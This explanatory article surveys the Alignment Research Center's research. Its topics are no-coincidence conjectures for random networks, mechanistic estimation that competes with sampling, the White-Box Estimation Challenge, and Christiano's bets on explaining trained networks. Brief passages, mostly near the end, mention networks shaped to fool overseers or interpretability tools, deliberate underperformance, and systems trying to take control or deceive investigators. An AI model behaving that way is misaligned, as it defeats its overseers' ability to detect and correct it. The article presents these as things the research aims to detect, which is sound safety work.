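De Bona also suggested that, under stronger assumptions, the verifier's running time might grow only in proportion to log(1/ε), where ε is the permitted share of false positives. Neyman pointed out that this would give a verifier that never errs. At n = 20 there are at most 2²⁶⁴'⁰⁰⁰ circuits of the size he proposed, so if ε is smaller than 2⁻²⁶⁴'⁰⁰⁰, even one false positive would exceed the permitted share. For ε just below that threshold, log₂(1/ε) is about 264,000, roughly the length of the circuit's description, so the verifier would still run in polynomial time. The conjecture would then be equivalent to NP = coNP. Neyman thinks it unlikely that anyone could show this so easily. He guesses that the running time might grow exponentially in 1/ε, as in De Bona's weaker result.

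### Random neural networks

Reversible circuits stand in for neural networks, but Aaronson warns that the two may differ in ways that matter. He and John Dunbar, an undergraduate at the University of Texas at Austin, therefore asked which random neural networks could replace the circuits.

Each layer of a network computes weighted sums of its inputs and applies a fixed activation function σ to each one. With some choices of σ, a deep network with random weights gives nearly the same output for every input. The ordinary Boolean circuits that ARC rejected had the same defect.

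Dunbar and Aaronson follow the correlation ρ between the network's internal values on two different inputs. For inputs made of +1s and −1s, ρ starts as the share of places where the inputs agree minus the share where they differ. In a very wide network, suitably scaled and without added constants, each layer replaces ρ by

g(ρ) = E[σ(z₁)σ(z₂)] / E[σ(z)²],

where E denotes an average, z is a standard normal variable, and z₁ and z₂ are two such variables with correlation ρ. At ρ = 0 the numerator is the square of the average of σ(z). Uncorrelated inputs therefore stay uncorrelated exactly when σ(z) averages zero. Dunbar and Aaronson show that for any nonlinear σ, repeated layers pull every starting value strictly between −1 and 1 towards one common limit, and that this limit is 0 exactly when σ has zero mean in this sense.

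The activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers by 0, fails the test. Its mean is 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and its mean square is 1/2, so one layer turns a correlation of 0 into 1/π, about 0.32. If we subtract the mean from ReLU, a correlation of 0 stays at 0, and each layer multiplies small correlations by about 0.73. (Aaronson's talk mistakenly gives the amount to subtract as 1/√π.) The table shows what happens to two inputs that agree in three quarters of their places.

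| Layers passed | Correlation with plain ReLU | Correlation with shifted ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.18 |

With plain ReLU, the correlation gradually rises to 1. Shifted ReLU also separates inputs that are almost identical. Two inputs that differ in one place out of n start with a correlation of 1 − 2/n. At first, each layer multiplies the difference between the correlation and 1 by about 1.47, so a depth proportional to log n is enough to separate them.

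These results are weaker than those for circuits. They hold for networks much wider than they are deep, and rely on an approximation with errors of order 1/n. The remaining dependence between outputs is polynomially small, rather than exponentially small as it is for reversible circuits. Dunbar and Aaronson note that matching the circuit results might require networks of exponential width.

Dunbar and Aaronson then state a no-coincidence conjecture for neural networks. The network has n inputs, n outputs, n units per layer, a depth proportional to log n, random Gaussian weights, and the activation function tanh, which has zero mean. The surprising property is that none of the 2ⁿ inputs made of +1s and −1s produces an output whose n entries are all negative. The two conditions on V are the same as for circuits. They take no position on whether the conjecture is true.

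As stated, it is almost certainly false, because the property is not rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs gives an all-negative output with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect an average of one such output per network. If the outputs are roughly independent, the chance that a network has none is about 1/e, or 37%. V has to accept every such network, so it cannot reject 99% of random ones.

The outputs are not fully independent, but this is unlikely to make the statement true. For any given input, the random weights of the last layer make each output entry independently positive or negative with equal probability, so the expected number of all-negative outputs is exactly one. For fewer than 1% of networks to have none, at least 98% would need to have exactly one, and there is no reason to expect that. Because tanh is an odd function, opposite inputs give opposite outputs, which can't both be all negative,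 but the estimate is still 1/e after allowing for this.

Giving the network more inputs or constraining fewer outputs fixes the problem. The version in Aaronson's talk has 2n input bits and n outputs, so we expect 2ⁿ inputs to give all-negative outputs. If the outputs for different inputs are independent, the chance that no input does so is about e^(−2ⁿ). This matches the estimate for P in reversible circuits, though independence is less well guaranteed here. Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as catastrophic behaviour, so that a network with the property never behaves catastrophically. He notes that one could even conjecture that a fast algorithm can recognize such networks without any advice. He and Dunbar have not settled the question for either kind of network or for circuits.

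## From circuits to neural networks: finding explanations and using them

If the conjecture is true, every circuit with property P has advice that V will accept, but finding that advice may take exponentially long. ARC needs advice that an algorithm can find with a reasonable amount of computation. The advice must also be about trained neural networks instead of reversible circuits, and about quantities such as the average loss or the probability of a serious failure instead of a yes-or-no property.

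### A version for transformers

One reader of Neyman's post thought that ARC should try to show that its conjecture implies the result ARC wants about networks. The reader sketched such a conjectured result for transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. In the sketch, a computable process generates random text that is much more predictable than a uniformly random string, and the surprising property is that a transformer has a low average loss when predicting this text. The conditions on V are the same two as before, with transformers in place of circuits.

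The reader pointed out that V can't test the transformer on a few fixed texts, because a transformer with a low average loss may still do badly on them. But if the average loss is low, at least one text has a loss no higher than the average, and the advice can supply the random bits that generate that text. A transformer with ordinary random starting weights spreads its predictions fairly evenly over the possible next words, so its loss is high on every text. V could therefore accept whenever the loss on the supplied text is low enough. The sketch would then be true for a reason that has little to do with explaining the transformer.

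Running a network on random texts gives an estimate of its average loss with little compute. An explanation is useful only if it does something that sampling can't do with as little compute, and ARC has organised its research around that comparison since 2025.

### Obfuscation

An obfuscator is a program that uses random bits to rewrite another program so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how it works. Michael Winer writes in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* that most cryptographers believe a strong form, called indistinguishability obfuscation, is possible. If two programs of the same size compute the same function, no polynomial-time algorithm could tell their obfuscated versions apart.

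Obfuscation raises the same issue as Vaintrob's secret keys. If someone obfuscates the circuit that negates every bit, the advice can be the original circuit and the random bits the obfuscator used. V can rerun the obfuscator, confirm that it produces the obfuscated circuit, and then examine the original instead. But someone who studies only the obfuscated circuit may have no fast way to find that advice.

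The weights of a neural network might obscure its workings in the same way. ARC proposes to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, so that the advice is built up along with the network. Winer believes tools for reading a network's internals will need this to work on a network that has been optimised to mislead them.

### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* (2025), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a training scheme that illustrates ARC's current aim. A detector labels each output of an AI model as catastrophic or not. One algorithm searches for the distribution of inputs that makes catastrophes most likely, while another adjusts the model to make them less likely. Both algorithms need the probability of a catastrophe, which sampling can't measure if catastrophes are very rare.

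Knowing the structure can greatly reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose the detector reports a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a one-in-a-million chance. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so it would take about 10¹⁸ samples on average to see one. Someone who knew the structure could estimate the three probabilities separately with about 3 million samples in total and multiply them.

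ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. It concerns any architecture M, meaning a family of computations with adjustable parameters θ, such as all networks of a given shape. According to the principle, there is an estimator G for each architecture, and for every choice of θ there is an advice string π, at most proportional in length to θ. Given θ, π and any tolerance ε > 0, G estimates the average output of M under three requirements:

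- G takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than running M on 1/ε² inputs;
- the squared error is at most ε² times the variance of M's output;
- G is mechanistic.

The first two requirements match what sampling achieves. With ε = 1/100, sampling uses 10,000 runs. If the output is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the sampling estimate is typically off by half a percentage point. G must do as well in a similar time.

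The principle as stated so far has a loophole, because π could contain the correct average. ARC closes it by giving M a second input, a context c. G must now estimate M's average output for a randomly chosen context, and its squared error, averaged over contexts, only has to match that of sampling. With 100 bits of context there are 2¹⁰⁰ different averages, far too many for π to list, but a π that describes how M works could help with all of them.

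A small example shows why ARC expects advice to be enough. Suppose a circuit has 100 input bits but only the first 10 affect its output, and by chance it outputs 1 in 49% of the 1,024 cases. The advice can identify the 10 bits that matter. Nothing explains the 49%, but G can find it by checking all 1,024 cases. If G has time to check only 512 cases, it can assume the others split evenly. Its typical error is then about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for sampling with 512 runs. The gain is modest because most of what G still doesn't know is due to chance, which is why ARC claims only to match sampling in general. ARC expects a much larger advantage on trained networks because they have more structure.

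### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Roughly, a mechanistic estimator deduces its answer from the structure of a computation, without extrapolating from the cases it has checked to those it hasn't. Winer illustrates this with the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If we check 1,000 random numbers and 520 qualify, sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic estimator may instead start from a default estimate of 50% and treat different numbers as unrelated. It then corrects only for the 1,000 numbers it has checked, which gives 50.000002%.

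The even split is right, since the prime number theorem implies that the share tends to 50%. If the true share were 60%, sampling would soon reveal it, but the mechanistic estimate would stay near 50% until the advice included a reason for the bias. The matching sampling principle can hold only if such a reason always exists and fits into the advice, so it depends on the no-coincidence principle.

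ARC hoped to replace the undefined word with a formal requirement. After N samples, the squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so the sum of these errors over all N is infinite, like 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …. ARC conjectured that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite sum, which would make it slightly more accurate than sampling. AI systems could then have searched for estimators using a formal test.

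*On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 2026) reports that an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample, which the team checked with the proof assistant Lean. The counterexample disproves a version of the conjecture that counts how often an algorithm looks up random data, and it makes the version about computing time very likely false. It does not disprove the matching sampling principle, and Hilton and colleagues are only slightly less confident in that principle. But they are more doubtful that a simple formal substitute for "mechanistic" exists. The proposed test was also too loose, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their sample points evenly, often pass it without being mechanistic. ARC now considers it a strategic mistake to have spent about a person-year on a problem that AI was likely to solve soon.

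### Finding the advice during training

The principle still guarantees only that advice exists. ARC therefore proposes a second form of the principle, called "train and explain". For every training algorithm T, which turns a string of random bits into a network's parameters, there should be an explaining algorithm E that turns the same random bits into advice. E may take at most a constant factor longer than T, and the advice must let G match sampling on average over the random bits.

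This version addresses obfuscation directly. If training included a step that scrambled the network, E would have the random bits used to scramble it. If finding the advice took as long as training the network, the total time would double, which the Alignment Research Center calls a small sacrifice for avoiding a catastrophe.

### Wide random networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with untrained networks, which have no learned structure for advice to describe. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, considers multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the layered networks that Dunbar and Aaronson studied, here with ReLU as the activation function. The weights are random and known, the inputs are independent standard normal variables, and the task is to estimate the network's average output.

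The method, cumulant propagation, passes a description of the probability distribution through the network instead of individual inputs. In the first layer, each weighted sum z is exactly normal, with mean 0 and a standard deviation s that we can calculate from the weights. The average of ReLU(z) is then about 0.40s, which is Dunbar and Aaronson's figure scaled by s. The second layer's sums are only approximately normal, because they add up many ReLU outputs that are not normal themselves. The algorithm therefore tracks cumulants, a series of statistics that begins with the mean and the covariance. The third cumulants measure skew, and all cumulants beyond the second are zero for a normal distribution. In a wide layer, each sum has many terms and is close to normal, so a few cumulants describe it well.

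Running a network of width n once takes about n² steps per layer, so sampling to within an error of ε takes about n²/ε² steps for a fixed depth. ARC's best algorithm takes about n/ε², which is n times faster. For ε = 1/n, for example, it takes about n³ steps instead of n⁴. The guarantee applies when the network is wide enough and ε is no larger than about 1/n.

In tests on networks with four hidden layers of width 256, the best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude of compute. In some cases they matched its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic, though they often took longer to run because ARC had not optimised the code for its hardware. They did even better at estimating the probabilities of rare events. N samples give almost no information about probabilities far below 1/N, but with similar compute the algorithms sometimes estimated probabilities 100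 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

ARC also trained one network to imitate another using only these estimates of the loss. This did not beat ordinary training, but it showed that mechanistic estimates can guide training. Training on such estimates could take into account a rare disaster that ordinary training may never sample.

The method becomes less effective as networks get deeper, and matching sampling on networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width is still an open problem. It also relies on random weights. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, and there are far too many to track them all. ARC suspects that advice, updated after each training step, could identify the ones that matter. It compares the random network to the base case of a proof by induction and the update to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

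ARC has also found competitive mechanistic estimates for other random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) covers random logical formulas and the permanents of random matrices, among others. None of these problems has learned parameters, so the results extend the base case but don't address the inductive step.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

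In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd offered prizes for better estimates of the average activity of random MLPs. Entrants could read the weights, sample, or combine the two. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC said it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

Phase 1 went against that expectation. The networks had a width of 256 and 32 layers, and the computing budget covered about 65,000 ordinary runs. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026), the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. But they were far from plain sampling. According to *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey by the entrant jamesrahenry, several strong entries use a set of 66,048 directions spread very evenly over a sphere, and save computing by skipping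 parts of the network that are almost never active.

One team, Puffi, submitted both kinds of method, and its sampling entry scored about 18 times better than its purely mechanistic one. But the sampling entry contained a correction computed partly from the weights, which reduced its error by 17.6%, so the most successful approach was a hybrid. Another team tested how well formulas could do by replacing their approximations with the true values. jamesrahenry recounts in *predicting a network without running* that even a method with the exact mean and covariance at every layer would have placed only about fifth.

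For Phase 2, the organisers changed the networks to a width of 1,024 and 16 layers to make cumulant propagation more competitive. *Everything we tried*, by the entrant 504aldo, describes a version of the method that ranked about tenth in September and scored about 200 times better than pure sampling. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote all the code for it. But 504aldo did not know how the leaders had achieved still better scores. Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026, and as of early December neither ARC nor AIcrowd appears to have published final results for either phase, so it is unclear whether the winning entries used sampling.

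Together the two phases support ARC's claim about wide networks and confirm that depth is a serious problem. They provide little evidence for or against the no-coincidence principle, because a random network has no learned behaviour to explain.

### Trained networks and real data

ARC has made much less progress on trained networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of tiny networks trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. The next largest that ARC has put substantial effort into has 432 parameters, and ARC does not fully understand it.

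David Matolcsi, who has worked with ARC, described obstacles to its agenda before work on the matching sampling principle accelerated. Winer says that Matolcsi's account leaves out much of what ARC now considers central, but he also lists many unsolved problems himself. ARC does not know how to encode structure as advice in general, or exactly how an estimator should use that advice. Winer admits that ARC has no non-trivial case that it fully understands, and says that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

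His best guess is that advice should be a kind of compression. For example, AlphaZero is a large network that learned board games by playing against itself, and all its weights are determined by a random seed and a short program containing the rules and the training algorithm. Running that program repeats the training, however, so useful advice might also include longer programs that run faster. Given a good description of this kind, a network would look like a typical random draw from some more structured distribution, and ARC could then apply its methods for random networks. ARC cautions in its post on wide networks that this does not yet work as stated. If a network begins by applying a hard-to-reverse function to its own weights, the structure that matters may be in the function's output rather than in the weights.

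Real data pose a further difficulty because the transformer version assumed a known process that generates text, and no one can deduce from first principles how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework. Winer would allow sampling to learn about the data, as long as the analysis of the network itself stays mechanistic. He reasons that training may have shaped the network to fool its overseers, but nothing has shaped the world's data that way.

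ARC's recent work has advanced tail risk estimation, one of the two uses that Neyman described. The other, mechanistic anomaly detection, is mostly on hold. Winer says that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and that he can't explain how it would work.

### Christiano's two bets

In August 2026 Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director. In *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), he argues that its plan depends on two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. He says that when a simulation or search algorithm has behaved surprisingly, people have in essentially every case eventually understood it well enough for their analysis to roughly match the results. He sees neural networks as more complex than these systems but not different in kind.

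The second bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have found thousands of patterns by hand and reliably explained them by hand. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights during training, now finds much more complex behaviour, and Christiano hopes that a similar search could find the explanations. He puts the chance of this below 50%. The historical evidence is weaker here, because patterns that people can find by hand may be unusually easy for people to explain.

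When a reader asked what an explanation of a chess program would look like, he replied that it should let an estimator predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing many games. It would not show that the program was "trying" to win. If the program deliberately played badly in some situations, the estimated chance of winning there should fall. Similarly, an estimator could give the probability that an investigation of an AI system's actions would find something badly wrong, and this probability should rise sharply if the system started trying to take control.

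This would not help if the system could also deceive the investigators, and Christiano concedes that such cases need more philosophical work. Another reader objected that even a complete explanation of a network's computation would not show which of its actions serve people's intentions, since that depends on the people and the situation. Winer says the most neglected part of ARC's agenda is the question of what to align a system to.

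Even if both bets succeed, ARC may run out of time. Christiano gives it about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently, to handle real-world data, and to answer questions about a network's behaviour that cannot be answered by sampling. If ARC is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that it will find out within six to twelve months.
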